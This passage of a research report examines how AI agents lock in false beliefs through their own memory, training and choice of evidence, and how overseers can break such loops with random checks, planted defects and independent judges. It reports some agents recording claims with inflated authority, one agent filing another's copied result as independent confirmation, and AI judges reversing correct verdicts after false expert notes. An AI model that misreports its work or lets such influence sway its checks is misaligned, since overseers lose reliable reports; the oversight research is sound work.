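| | Claim not saved | Claim saved |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 35.6% | 68.1% |
| Second chat on a different subject | 17.8% | 43.4% |
| Latest models from four developers | 16.8% | 40.8% |

Part of the gap may arise because the agents chose what to save, and a claim that a model already treats as plausible is more likely both to enter its notes and to appear in its later answers. But comparing runs of the same task narrows the overall gap only slightly, from 32.5 to 28.4 points. In 38.8 per cent of runs, the agent recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it, and in 25 per cent it left out where the claim came from.

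Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of self-selected notes in *MemSyco-Bench* by inserting the memory themselves. They asked models factual questions with and without a remark from the user's past that pointed to a wrong answer. All three models they tried did worse with the remark. DeepSeek-V4-Flash dropped the most, from 56.1 to 40.2 per cent correct. A false memory can even override an answer the model has worked out. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) describes an agent that recognised that the right answer to a sum was 61 but replied 122, because a stored example had linked the word "Tuesday" to doubling.

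The agent's own errors can enter memory in the same way. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, put one false statement into an assistant's reply in the third turn of a simulated dialogue and tracked it for 12 more turns. They controlled whether the error could enter the assistant's memory, the user's next question, or both. When it could enter both, the false statement appeared in about 60 per cent of the next replies from two small models, and in 4 to 7 per cent of replies 12 turns after the error. A direct question could still bring the error out after it had vanished from ordinary replies, so an assistant that has stopped repeating a mistake may still hold it.

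These experiments show that stored claims change answers. They did not measure whether a stored claim also changes which evidence an agent looks for next, as a self-confirming loop requires. Xiao and Yu's dead-end logs come closest to testing this, since a record of failed searches made most models less likely to change direction.

### Correcting the notes

In one of Xiao and colleagues' two models, restoring the memory to its correct state removed more of the remaining error (70.2 per cent) than restoring the dialogue did (27.5 per cent). Restoring both removed 98.3 per cent.

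Mao and colleagues found the same order when they tested corrections on one model, MiniMax-M3. In one framework, answers on the same subject relied on the claim 36.3 per cent of the time without any correction. This fell to 33.6 per cent when the user retracted the claim in conversation, and to 30.3 per cent when the user asked the agent to correct or delete its note. Telling the agent to treat every note as unverified reduced it most, to 27.8 per cent.

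An agent that ignores its notes out of general distrust also loses the true ones, and this measure leaves out that loss. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) found that agents ignored a passive label on a doubtful memory, while telling them to distrust their memories made them give up the decision rather than judge better. It recommends preserving the original degree of doubt when the agent writes the note, and having a second source to check against. *Understanding and Mitigating Inference-Time Overreliance Using Agentic Memory* (2026) describes a more specific label that worked. An agent had stored "yes" as the answer to whether an argument was logically valid, then gave the same answer when asked whether its conclusion was true. It answered correctly once the memory stated which question the "yes" belonged to.

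Mao and colleagues also tried strongly instructing the agent not to save the claim. This cut the share of runs that saved it from 22.8 to 14.2 per cent, and reliance on the claim fell from 35.3 to 29.3 per cent. By their figures for this model, the drop in saving would explain only about two of those six percentage points. The instruction probably also made the agent more careful about what it did write down.

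A second source helps only if it is independent. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) found that, in memories that several agents write to, the form of the second source mattered more than whether the claim was true, even when that source was a perfect copy. The auditor's four matching notes would pass a check based on the form of the sources.

### Keeping observations apart from conclusions

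Many agents turn their experience into general rules and keep revising them. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 a set of 19 grid puzzles that it could already solve without help. The model updated its rules after each puzzle and could see the correct solutions as it did so. After ten rounds, it solved only 53 per cent of the same puzzles. When it wrote its rules from the whole set at once, it still solved them all.

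To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues fed the model the same examples in the same order and varied only how it could update its memory.

| What the agent could do | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Rewrite its existing rules | 43.2% |
| Add rules, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete rules, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Add rules, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw examples and write no rules | 76.6% |

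Hiding the old rules improved performance by 20 points when the agent could only add new ones. The examples were fixed, so the agent's earlier conclusions biased how it interpreted new cases, not which cases it saw. An agent that chose its own cases could be biased in both ways.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, studied agents whose rules influenced their later experience. An agent that follows a faulty rule stores a record of its actions, and it may then derive the same rule from that record. Deleting the rule leaves those records in place. Wang and colleagues found that in most of six settings, rules descended from apparently harmful ones were more often harmful themselves. They caution that this is only an association, which harder tasks might explain.

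Their remedy is to keep records of actions and outcomes, write advice from them for each new task, and discard the advice afterwards. Across three models and three sets of tasks, this method averaged a success rate of 59.9 per cent, compared with 53.5 per cent for agents that kept only raw records and 49.3 per cent for those that kept both records and rules. In four direct comparisons, discarding the advice beat saving it by 3 to 28 points. This is good evidence for storing observations separately, though the tests measured task success, not whether any particular false belief survived.

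Raw records can preserve mistakes too. When Xiao and colleagues stored each exchange as a separate entry, the false one stayed in memory, but it gradually disappeared when the model rewrote its memory after every turn. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that a driving agent that stored its own imperfect runs performed worse than a version whose memory contained the correct routes. For the auditor, a useful record would list the files opened, the reason for choosing them and the results, with any conclusion in a separate field, so that readers could tell unopened files from clean ones. Recording the probability of choosing each file would also allow the reweighting used in adaptive experiments, but this remains a proposal for agent memory.

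### Why reinforcement learning neglects rare actions

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward. Its policy gives the probability that it will choose each action in each situation. Because the policy produces the attempts, it also determines the data the model learns from next.

Take a single choice between actions A and B, with average rewards r_A and r_B. The network gives A a score θ, which translates into a selection probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The expected reward is

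J = p r_A + (1 − p) r_B.

Training changes θ in proportion to its effect on J. Since a small change in θ changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, the average learning signal is

dJ/dθ = p(1 − p)(r_A − r_B).

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is one half and 0.0099 when p is 1 per cent. The signal is then about 25 times weaker, even if A's advantage over B is the same. The delay grows faster than the signal weakens, because a small change in the score also has less effect on a small probability. In the table, A's reward is higher by 1 and each update moves θ by a tenth of the average signal.

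| A's starting probability | Signal compared with even odds | Updates needed to reach even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 130 |
| 1% | 4% | 1,080 |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 10,100 |

Unlike the greedy auditor, this agent never rules A out completely, so it could in principle correct its mistake, but training may end first. Real updates also depend on which attempts the agent happens to make. A common method samples several answers to the same problem and rewards those that beat the group's average. If each of eight answers has a 1 per cent chance of trying A, 92 per cent of groups will contain no attempt at it and so provide no direct evidence about it. A few unlucky failures early on can therefore have a lasting effect. In a large network, training on other problems may also raise or lower A's probability, so the formula describes only the direct effect.

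### Entropy collapse and the entropy bonus

Researchers track this loss of variety with entropy. For two actions with probabilities p and 1 − p, entropy is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). It is 0.69 when both actions are equally likely and 0.056 when one has a probability of 1 per cent. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes entropy collapse as a premature narrowing of what a model generates during training.

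*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 training steps. For a choice between two actions, the probability of the less likely one would fall from about 4.6 to 1.3 per cent. This loss of variety multiplies over a long task. Over 20 independent choices, the same drop in entropy per choice would reduce variety from the equivalent of 43 equally likely routes to four.

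Entropy can also fall because training is working, since a policy should become more consistent as it learns what works. *Long-MDR* (2026), on training research agents, therefore diagnoses collapse only when entropy keeps falling after rewards have stopped improving. Entropy also reflects variety in wording. An agent could phrase its plans in many ways and still open billing every time, so it would help trainers to separately track which component it opens.

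The usual countermeasure is an entropy bonus, which adds β times the entropy to the reward. In the two-action case, the learning signal becomes

p(1 − p) × [r_A − r_B + β ln((1 − p)/p)].

When p is 1 per cent and β is 0.1, the bonus has the same effect as raising A's reward by 0.46. This can keep a neglected action in use, but if A is truly worse by 0.3, the agent will still choose it 4.7 per cent of the time indefinitely. The factor p(1 − p) also multiplies the bonus, so the bonus is much better at preventing a collapse than at reversing one.

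That may be one reason *Long-MDR* returns to a version of the model saved before the collapse, then resumes training with a stronger bonus and smaller updates. It argues against a strong bonus from the start, since early training already includes plenty of exploration and extra pressure to explore can stop the model from building on new successes. *STARE* (2026) finds that results depend heavily on the size of the bonus, and that sampling unlikely words more often only delays collapse. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) notes that such remedies can make training unstable or limit how far rewards improve.

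A trainer could instead assign some actions at random, for example by requiring A in a random 5 per cent of attempts. If the trainer reweights the results by their logged selection probabilities, the average signal is still p(1 − p)(r_A − r_B), but it is less noisy. If the trainer counts the assigned attempts in full, without reweighting, the signal at p = 1 per cent becomes about six times stronger, but training no longer exactly follows the policy's own expected reward. These figures come from the two-action formula, and the method still needs testing on language-model agents.

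Selection probabilities are also harder to log for an agent than for a bandit algorithm, because an agent can express the same decision, such as opening a login file, in many different words. A trainer could estimate the probability by running the agent 100 times from the same point. If the agent never chose to open the file, the true probability could still be as high as about 3 per cent.

### When the policy chooses what people rate

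Many tasks have no automatic score, so trainers often use a reward model, a second network that learns from human ratings to predict how good an output is. If people rate only what the current policy produces, the feedback is selective. The errors that last are again underestimates, in this case of how good the types of answer that the policy has stopped producing are.

Suppose the reward model undervalues answers that begin by looking for counter-evidence, and the policy now produces them once in 1,000 attempts. A batch of 5,000 rated answers will include about five. If the trainer reserved 5 per cent of the batch for answers spread evenly over ten approaches, including this one, the batch would include about 30. The reserved answers could come from other models, people or older versions of the policy. This argument is based on the logic of selective feedback, not on an experiment.

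Trainers also need test data that the agent did not choose, such as a random sample of files from both components. Such a test can still mislead if the important cases are rare. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly revised its own instructions for finding symptoms in medical records. For a symptom that 3 per cent of patients had, it reached 95 per cent accuracy without detecting a single case. A second agent that tried to steer the revisions made the instability worse, while one that picked the best version afterwards prevented the failure. That system did not choose its own data, so its results apply only to the testing problem. A random sample must contain enough of the neglected cases, and the trainer must score them separately.

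### Taking one's own actions as evidence

An agent can also keep a false belief even when it observes evidence against it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains how this can happen when a sequence model, which learns to predict the next step in a record, acts by following its own predictions.

Ortega and colleagues give an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of this expert will correctly predict that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. When the model has to choose without information about where the prize is, it picks a box at random but treats the choice as if the expert had made it. It then predicts with certainty that the box contains the prize, although the true chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call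 this mistake a delusion.

The error lies in one term of Bayes' rule. Let h be a hypothesis, a the action and o the observation that follows. Someone watching the expert should use

P(h | a, o) ∝ P(h) × P(a | h) × P(o | h, a).

The middle term is there because the expert's choice is evidence of what the expert knows. It must be removed when the model chooses the action, because the model's own choice provides no such evidence. Treating an action as an intervention means that the agent learns from the action's effects but not from the fact that it took the action. The choice probabilities cancel for an ordinary Bayesian learner, but they don't cancel here because the model learned them from an expert who knew the truth.

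The delusion can grow even when every result counts against it. Suppose a fault is equally likely to be in login or billing. Experts who know where it is open a login file 90 per cent of the time when the fault is in login and 20 per cent of the time when it is in billing. A login file looks clean half the time if the fault is in login, and always if it is in billing. The model opens login files and finds each one clean.

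| Clean login files seen | Belief that login is at fault, counting own choices as evidence | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 69% | 33% |
| 2 | 84% | 20% |
| 3 | 92% | 11% |

Each clean login file halves the odds that login is at fault, but each decision to open one of its files multiplies them by 4.5. The odds rise overall, which makes the model more likely to open login again.

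Ortega and colleagues show that a model can learn the right treatment if trainers use different error signals for observations and actions. For observations, the model learns to predict what actually happened. For actions, the model chooses its own, and the trainer corrects it towards what the expert would have done. The resulting agent behaves like Thompson sampling. The method requires an expert who can supply those corrections, and the trainer must know which hidden facts guided the expert. If the model can see everything the expert knew, the problem disappears. Trainers who use recordings of skilled people could therefore include the bug report or tip that each person had read, though how much this would help current agents is untested.

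More recent evidence is indirect. In Xiao and Yu's experiment, agents responded in much the same way to failed searches whether these were described as their own or another assistant's. A model that discounted only its own choices might have responded differently, but the other assistant had no inside knowledge either, so treating the two alike was reasonable. Xiao and colleagues planted errors in models' replies, and the models later repeated them. This also resembles the delusion, because the errors appeared to be the models' own statements, but a model that relied on any text in its context would do the same. A clearer test would show a model the same sequence of choices twice, described once as the work of someone who knew the answer and once as the model's own uninformed guesses, and compare how much its belief changed each time.

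## How can an overseer detect and break the loop?

An overseer is a person, organisation or second system responsible for checking an agent's work. The overseer of the auditor that abandoned login could reread the auditor's log and find nothing that contradicts its belief about login. The overseer needs observations chosen independently of the agent's beliefs, or at least a way to notice that such observations are missing.

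### Why measured accuracy can mislead

Suppose an agent rates 1,000 files for risk, opens the 100 it rates highest and finds defects in 30 of them. The overseer can confirm all 30, but the log would be the same whether 2 per cent or 20 per cent of the 900 unopened files were defective. The agent would have found 30 of 48 defective files in the first case and 30 of 210 in the second.

Lakkaraju and co-authors named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). In their example of bail, a court learns whether a defendant will fail to return for trial only if the judge releases that defendant. Anyone testing a prediction program therefore has outcomes only for people judges thought safe enough to release. Medicine has a similar problem called verification bias. As *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains, estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong when only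 selected patients get the definitive test.

Contraction, a partial solution from Lakkaraju and co-authors, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose one judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and another releases 70. The program ranks the first judge's 90 by risk and hypothetically detains the riskiest 20, leaving 70 people whose outcomes the court knows. The researcher can then compare their outcomes with those of the second judge's 70. The comparison is fair only if both judges see similar defendants, and it provides no information about the ten whom even the lenient judge detained. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that when experts all agree about some type of case, that type may never appear in the labelled data, so a model can only extrapolate to it. An overseer could compare thorough and hasty agents in the same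 way, but would learn nothing about files that all of them skip.

### Checking neglected cases at random

The most direct test is to check a random sample of the cases the agent passed over. If 60 checks turn up no errors, the overseer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate among all the passed-over cases is below about 5 per cent. At a 5 per cent error rate, the chance of 60 clean checks would be 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6 per cent. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of clean checks, so ruling out an error rate above 1 per cent takes about 300 clean checks, and above 0.1 per cent about 3,000.

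The overseer has to sample from the neglected cases. If login files make up a tenth of the collection and the overseer draws 60 files from the whole of it, only about six will be login files. Even if all six are clean, that is compatible with a defect rate as high as 39 per cent among login files.

In the audit, 10 per cent of login files are defective, so 60 chosen at random would all be clean only about once in 550 tries. Checking 60 files would almost certainly disprove a note that read "login is clean", but it would be much less likely to disprove a belief that the rate is 5 per cent. A typical sample would contain six defective files, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 4 to 21 per cent, and that range includes 5 per cent.

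### What random tax audits cost and taught

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has the auditor's problem on a national scale. It chooses most of its audits because it expects them to find unpaid tax, and it learns what a taxpayer owed only by auditing. It therefore also runs the National Research Program, which sorts tax returns into groups by characteristics such as income and audits a random sample from each. These random audits made up about 2 per cent of audited returns for tax year 2014, according to *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024). The IRS fitted one of its main formulas for choosing targets only to the random audits, which broke the loop because the results of targeted audits did not feed back into the formula.

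The IRS has also gone years without random audits. At a congressional hearing in 1995, witnesses complained that an earlier version of the programme put a heavy burden on the people it selected. A House committee proposed a tax credit of up to $3,000 for their expenses, but the proposal failed and the IRS came under pressure to stop the audits. When GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, published *Tax Administration* (2002), the latest measurement of taxpayers' compliance still came from returns for 1988, and the IRS worried that it was getting worse at choosing whom to audit. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, the IRS's in-house advocate for taxpayers, says in *Compensate Taxpayers for “No Change” National Research Program Audits* (2024) that the old formulas for choosing audits probably led to more audits of honest taxpayers and less revenue. It still wants the IRS to compensate people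 whose random audits find nothing wrong, since they may spend time and money on an examination that mainly benefits others.

*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) measured how much revenue random selection gives up, using records of random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population of taxpayers. Each year, each method chose 600 returns from more than 10,000 and received the results a year later. It then estimated the average underpayment across all taxpayers. The table gives averages over 20 runs. Bias is the error that remains after averaging the runs, and spread is the standard deviation between them.

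| How the method chose audits | Revenue found | Bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate | Audits that changed almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Greedy, with 10% at random | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| All at random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

The greedy rule did not get stuck here, and the revenue differences among the first three methods could be due to chance. Henderson and colleagues suggest that taxpayers vary so much, both within each year and from one year to the next, that choosing the cases with the highest predictions already produces a wide range of cases. But the greedy rule misjudged the average underpayment by 16 per cent, which someone who looked only at revenue would not have noticed.

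Henderson and colleagues designed adaptive bin sampling, which groups tax returns by predicted risk and draws more from the riskier groups, but gives every group some chance of selection. It then applies inverse-probability weighting, which nearly eliminates the bias but makes any single estimate very noisy. Counting both bias and spread, the typical error is about 31 per cent for this method, 19 for the greedy rule, 15 for fully random selection and 10 for the greedy rule with a tenth of its selections made at random. Henderson and colleagues still prefer their own method for government use, because public agencies often need estimates that are guaranteed to be unbiased. An overseer of an AI agent mostly wants to know whether a belief is badly wrong, and might reasonably choose the greedy rule with a tenth of selections made at random.

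Random audits have also revealed a problem that targeted audits could not. Elzayn and colleagues estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, although it doesn't record race. Ordinary audit records can't show whether this reflected differences in unpaid tax, because they leave out everyone the IRS did not audit. Using nearly 72,000 random audits, the researchers found that among people claiming a tax credit for low earners, the IRS audited Black claimants more often than others who had underpaid by similar amounts. If the IRS had tried to find the most unpaid tax of any kind among these claimants, it would have audited Black claimants less often than others. The gap came largely from a policy of looking for wrongly claimed credits ahead of other errors, such as unreported business income.

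Examiners can still miss errors in a random sample. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) reports an IRS estimate that examiners miss nearly half of what individuals underreport. The IRS adjusts for this by estimating what its best examiner would have found, which raised its figure for the tax lost from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. The adjustment can't include errors that every examiner misses. In a small pilot, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers and regular examiners reviewed the same returns and generally flagged different issues. An overseer could likewise have two reviewers with different training examine the same random cases.

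### When the overseer looks where it expects trouble

An overseer can also get caught in a loop. Suppose it supervises two agents that each make an error in one report out of ten, but it trusts the second more. If it reviews 90 of the first agent's reports and 10 of the second's, it will typically log nine errors for the first and one for the second, which will seem to justify its distrust of the first.

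The IRS has come to rely less on random samples of tax returns in its research. Its random sample shrank from about 45,000 returns for 2001 to 14,200 for 2015. For 2021 the research programme covered 4,000 returns, but the IRS selected 2,500 of them because a model predicted a large change in tax. The other 1,500 came from random draws in which every return had a chance of selection. If those draws were uniform, there would be more than a 20% chance that they included no example of a new kind of error found on one return in a thousand. GAO found that the IRS had adopted the new selection method without a plan for evaluating it.

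To make up for the smaller samples, the IRS is exploring ways to include data from targeted audits in its estimates. This could work if analysts know how likely each return was to be selected. Otherwise, including the data will bring back the selective labels problem that the programme was meant to solve.

### Planted cases and recorded predictions

A random check will usually miss rare errors, so an overseer may prefer to plant some. It could hide ten defects in a copy of the billing code and ten in a copy of the login code, then see how many the agent reports. If the agent finds eight in billing and none in login, either it isn't looking in login or it can't recognise defects there, and a record of the files it opened would show which. The overseer can also use the planted defects to estimate roughly how many real ones the agent missed. If the agent finds eight of the ten planted billing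 defects and 24 real ones, it has probably missed about six real ones, provided they are as easy to find as the planted ones.

That condition often fails, because an overseer can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of. An agent may also handle planted cases differently if it can tell them from real ones. The fictional worlds that Xiao and Yu built avoid some of these problems, but few overseers can replace the agent's real work with an invented world.

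An overseer can sometimes check an agent's conclusion against an answer that is already known. Kim (2026), in *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery*, gave 16 separate sessions of one AI agent a week to find the best material for storing methane in a database of 12,499 porous structures. An audit hidden from the agent had already identified 406 entries whose electric charges did not balance. One was a copper compound that had lost some of its charged components when the database's compilers cleaned up the file, leaving a gap that looked like extra room for methane. The agent named this compound as the best material in 15 of the 16 sessions and never examined it in the other.

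At least ten agents noticed something odd, such as exposed copper atoms or a very low density, but thought it explained the compound's excellent performance. One calculated that the copper carried a charge of +8, then balanced it with negative groups that were not in the file.

An overseer can make this kind of reinterpretation harder by asking the agent for predictions before it looks. The agent could write down that a complete structure should have no net charge and that it will reject any entry that fails this test. A charge of +8 would then be a failed prediction, which the overseer could recognize without understanding much chemistry. The prediction has to be specific, since a vague one fits almost any result.

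Recorded predictions don't help if the agent also chooses which cases to predict. The greedy auditor would score very well, because its predictions about billing are accurate and it makes none about login. The overseer can combine the two tests by having the agent state a defect probability for each of 60 randomly drawn login files before opening them. The overseer should also score each component separately, because a good overall score can hide a bad one for a small group, just as total revenue hid the monopolist's error.

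### Finding where the evidence was lost

If an agent reaches a wrong conclusion despite available counter-evidence, an overseer can narrow down the cause using a log that separates which evidence was available, retrieved, opened and used.

| How far the counter-evidence got | Likely cause | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Available, but not in any search results | Narrow queries | Have someone else write some queries |
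| Retrieved, but not opened | The agent's choice, or the order of results | Assign documents or shuffle the results |
| Opened, but not used in the answer | Biased reading, or a good reason to reject it | Have a second reader judge it without the agent's conclusion |

The software that runs the tools should keep this log, since an agent's account may leave out what it thought unimportant. The first row is the hardest to check outside a test, because the overseer needs a list of what exists. A log also can't easily show whether the agent used a document, since an answer can cite a source that had no influence on it. The overseer can get better evidence by running the same task twice, once with the suspected belief in the agent's notes and once without it. If the agent opens the same documents both times but gives different answers, the problem is how it reads them.

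Independent evidence can reveal a problem even if the overseer doesn't know where to look. For example, employers and banks report many payments directly to the IRS. According to IRS estimates cited by GAO, people misreport about 1 per cent of income when there is substantial reporting like this, and about 55 per cent when there is little or none. Some of the difference must be due to deterrence, since people know that the IRS can check. For the auditor, customers' complaints could serve as independent evidence. But complaints will be uneven, like residents' reports to the police, and a defect that silently loses data may produce none at all.

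### How much is agreement worth?

Running several agents on the same task seems an obvious safeguard. In the earlier example, a greedy learner had a two-in-three chance of abandoning the better option. If ten such learners work independently, the probability that all abandon it is (2/3)¹⁰, or 1.7 per cent, so at least one will almost certainly keep trying it and learn that it is better.

Now suppose the ten learners share only the result of the first try. That try fails 40 per cent of the time, and all ten then abandon the better option immediately. If it succeeds, each has a 4/9 chance of abandoning the option later, and the chance that all ten do so is negligible. Sharing that one observation therefore raises the probability that all ten abandon the better option from 1.7 to 40 per cent. Learners with the same misspecified model can do worse still, since they may all settle on the same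 false belief even with separate data.

Kim's agents shared a database as well as a model. They searched in different ways, examining from about 100 to 5,000 structures, so some of their agreement was informative. Apart from the faulty entry, they kept reporting the same few materials, and their reports included all nine of the best structures from a separate calculation. But different search methods could not correct an error in the file that all the agents read. Half of the agents also had to pass enforced checks, including a rerun of their final calculation. All eight of these agents reproduced their result, compared with one of the other eight, yet seven of them still named the faulty compound because they had correctly repeated a calculation on the wrong structure.

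Using different models provides less independence than one might expect. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 per cent correctly. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to have more strongly correlated errors, so upgrading all the agents may not help either. Adding more agents also has a limit, because *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) shows mathematically that failures with a shared cause set a floor on the error of a majority vote. If all the agents fail together on 5 per cent of tasks, a thousand agents will still get those tasks wrong.

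Agents that read one another's notes can make the loop harder to detect. In *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), two agents working on the same software made nearly identical changes from the same starting point and got the same score. One then filed its result as an independent confirmation of the other's.

Overseers can deliberately start parallel agents from different queries. *Beyond Parallel Sampling* (Murali, Coelho and colleagues, 2026) found that parallel search agents often begin with almost the same query, retrieve the same documents and fail together. On one question, all four runs found the same wrong NASA award number. The researchers had the model propose 16 opening queries at once and started the four runs from the ones that differed most. For most models, this raised by five to seven percentage points the share of multi-step questions that at least one run answered correctly.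 Making the model's choices more random helped less. Counting a question as solved when any run gets it right doesn't show that anyone could tell which answer was right, but the gains also held when another system combined the four answers into one.

### Can an AI judge check the agent?

Many developers have a second language model judge an agent's work, and some give the judge tools to run code, query databases and inspect files. Gathering its own evidence should make the judge harder to mislead. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. The models judged whether agents had completed tasks from five datasets, including fixing software and working with files and databases. The right answers came from the datasets' own automatic checks.

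Each model judged every case three times on its own, then three more times with a note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict. The note was false whenever the judge's original verdict was correct. These false notes led every judge to reverse some correct verdicts on every dataset, and up to 40 per cent in the worst combination of judge and dataset. In one case, a judge confirmed that the agent had transferred all 200 rows of a database, as the task required, but still failed it.

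Brown and colleagues compared the runs with and without the note. In 67 per cent of Sonnet's harmful reversals and 75 per cent of Opus's, the judge investigated properly and reached the right conclusion before deferring to the expert. The other two models more often stopped looking too soon or invented support for the note. The Claude judges also reversed more correct verdicts in runs where they took more steps. This may be because harder cases need more steps, but the result gives no reason to think that telling these judges to look harder would help.

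Notes that asserted a fault influenced Sonnet much more than notes that asked it to check for one. Notes also had more effect when they were worded confidently or claimed expertise. Even a remark from someone who admitted to having "only skimmed" the work overturned about one in ten correct verdicts. In practice, a cheaper model often screens the work first and passes its opinion to the judge. If the judge defers to that opinion, the overseer sees two matching opinions but has only one independent assessment. If developers then train the first model on the judge's verdicts, they train it to treat its own mistakes as correct.

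Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Sonnet. The last two columns show how often the note changed the verdict.

| Remedy | Correct verdict, false note | Wrong verdict, true note |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line warning not to defer to earlier reviews | 5% | 12% |
| Written guidance based on the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Requirement to cite evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
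| Second pass to overturn unsupported failures | 16% | 29% |

The one-line warning protected the most correct verdicts, but it also made the judge ignore many correct notes. By these figures, the warning improves accuracy only if the judge is right in more than about 58 per cent of its disagreements with the reviewer. The real benefit may be smaller, because Brown and colleagues wrote the warning knowing what kind of note the judge would see. An overseer could instead have the judge record a verdict before it sees the note, so that at least the first verdict is independent of the reviewer. The overseer could then show the judge the note and ask which evidence justifies any change.

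### Who should choose the next observations?

Once an overseer suspects a loop, the agent should not choose the observations that test it. If the neglected cases are on a list, as login files are, a random draw is enough. Open-ended research has no such list, so somebody has to propose alternatives, preferably without knowing which hypothesis the agent favours. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) includes instructions for a lead agent to give other agents the task and source material but withhold the favoured hypothesis, let them compare notes only after they have recorded their findings, and redirect any that converge. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* suggests reserving an experiment at regular intervals for a mechanism the agent has never tried, however unlikely it thinks success is. That proposal comes from a single run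 and still needs testing.

The number of checks matters more than their share of the budget. The IRS could learn a lot from 2 per cent of its audits because it carried out hundreds of thousands. Two per cent of the auditor's 40 inspections a round is less than one file. At 10 per cent, the auditor would open four random login files a round and take 15 rounds to reach 60. An overseer with a specific suspicion would do better to order all 60 in one batch, which takes a round and a half. The overseer should also fix that number in advance, so that nobody stops early because the results so far are convenient.

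After that, the overseer can use a smaller reserve to look for new mistakes. Henderson and colleagues' simulation suggests a tenth as a starting point. On average, that share cut the greedy rule's bias by more than half and lowered revenue by about 5 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The right share will be lower where checks are expensive, and the overseer should use a copy for any check that could do lasting harm. Somebody other than the agent should control the reserve, because nearly every check will look like a waste by the agent's own estimates.
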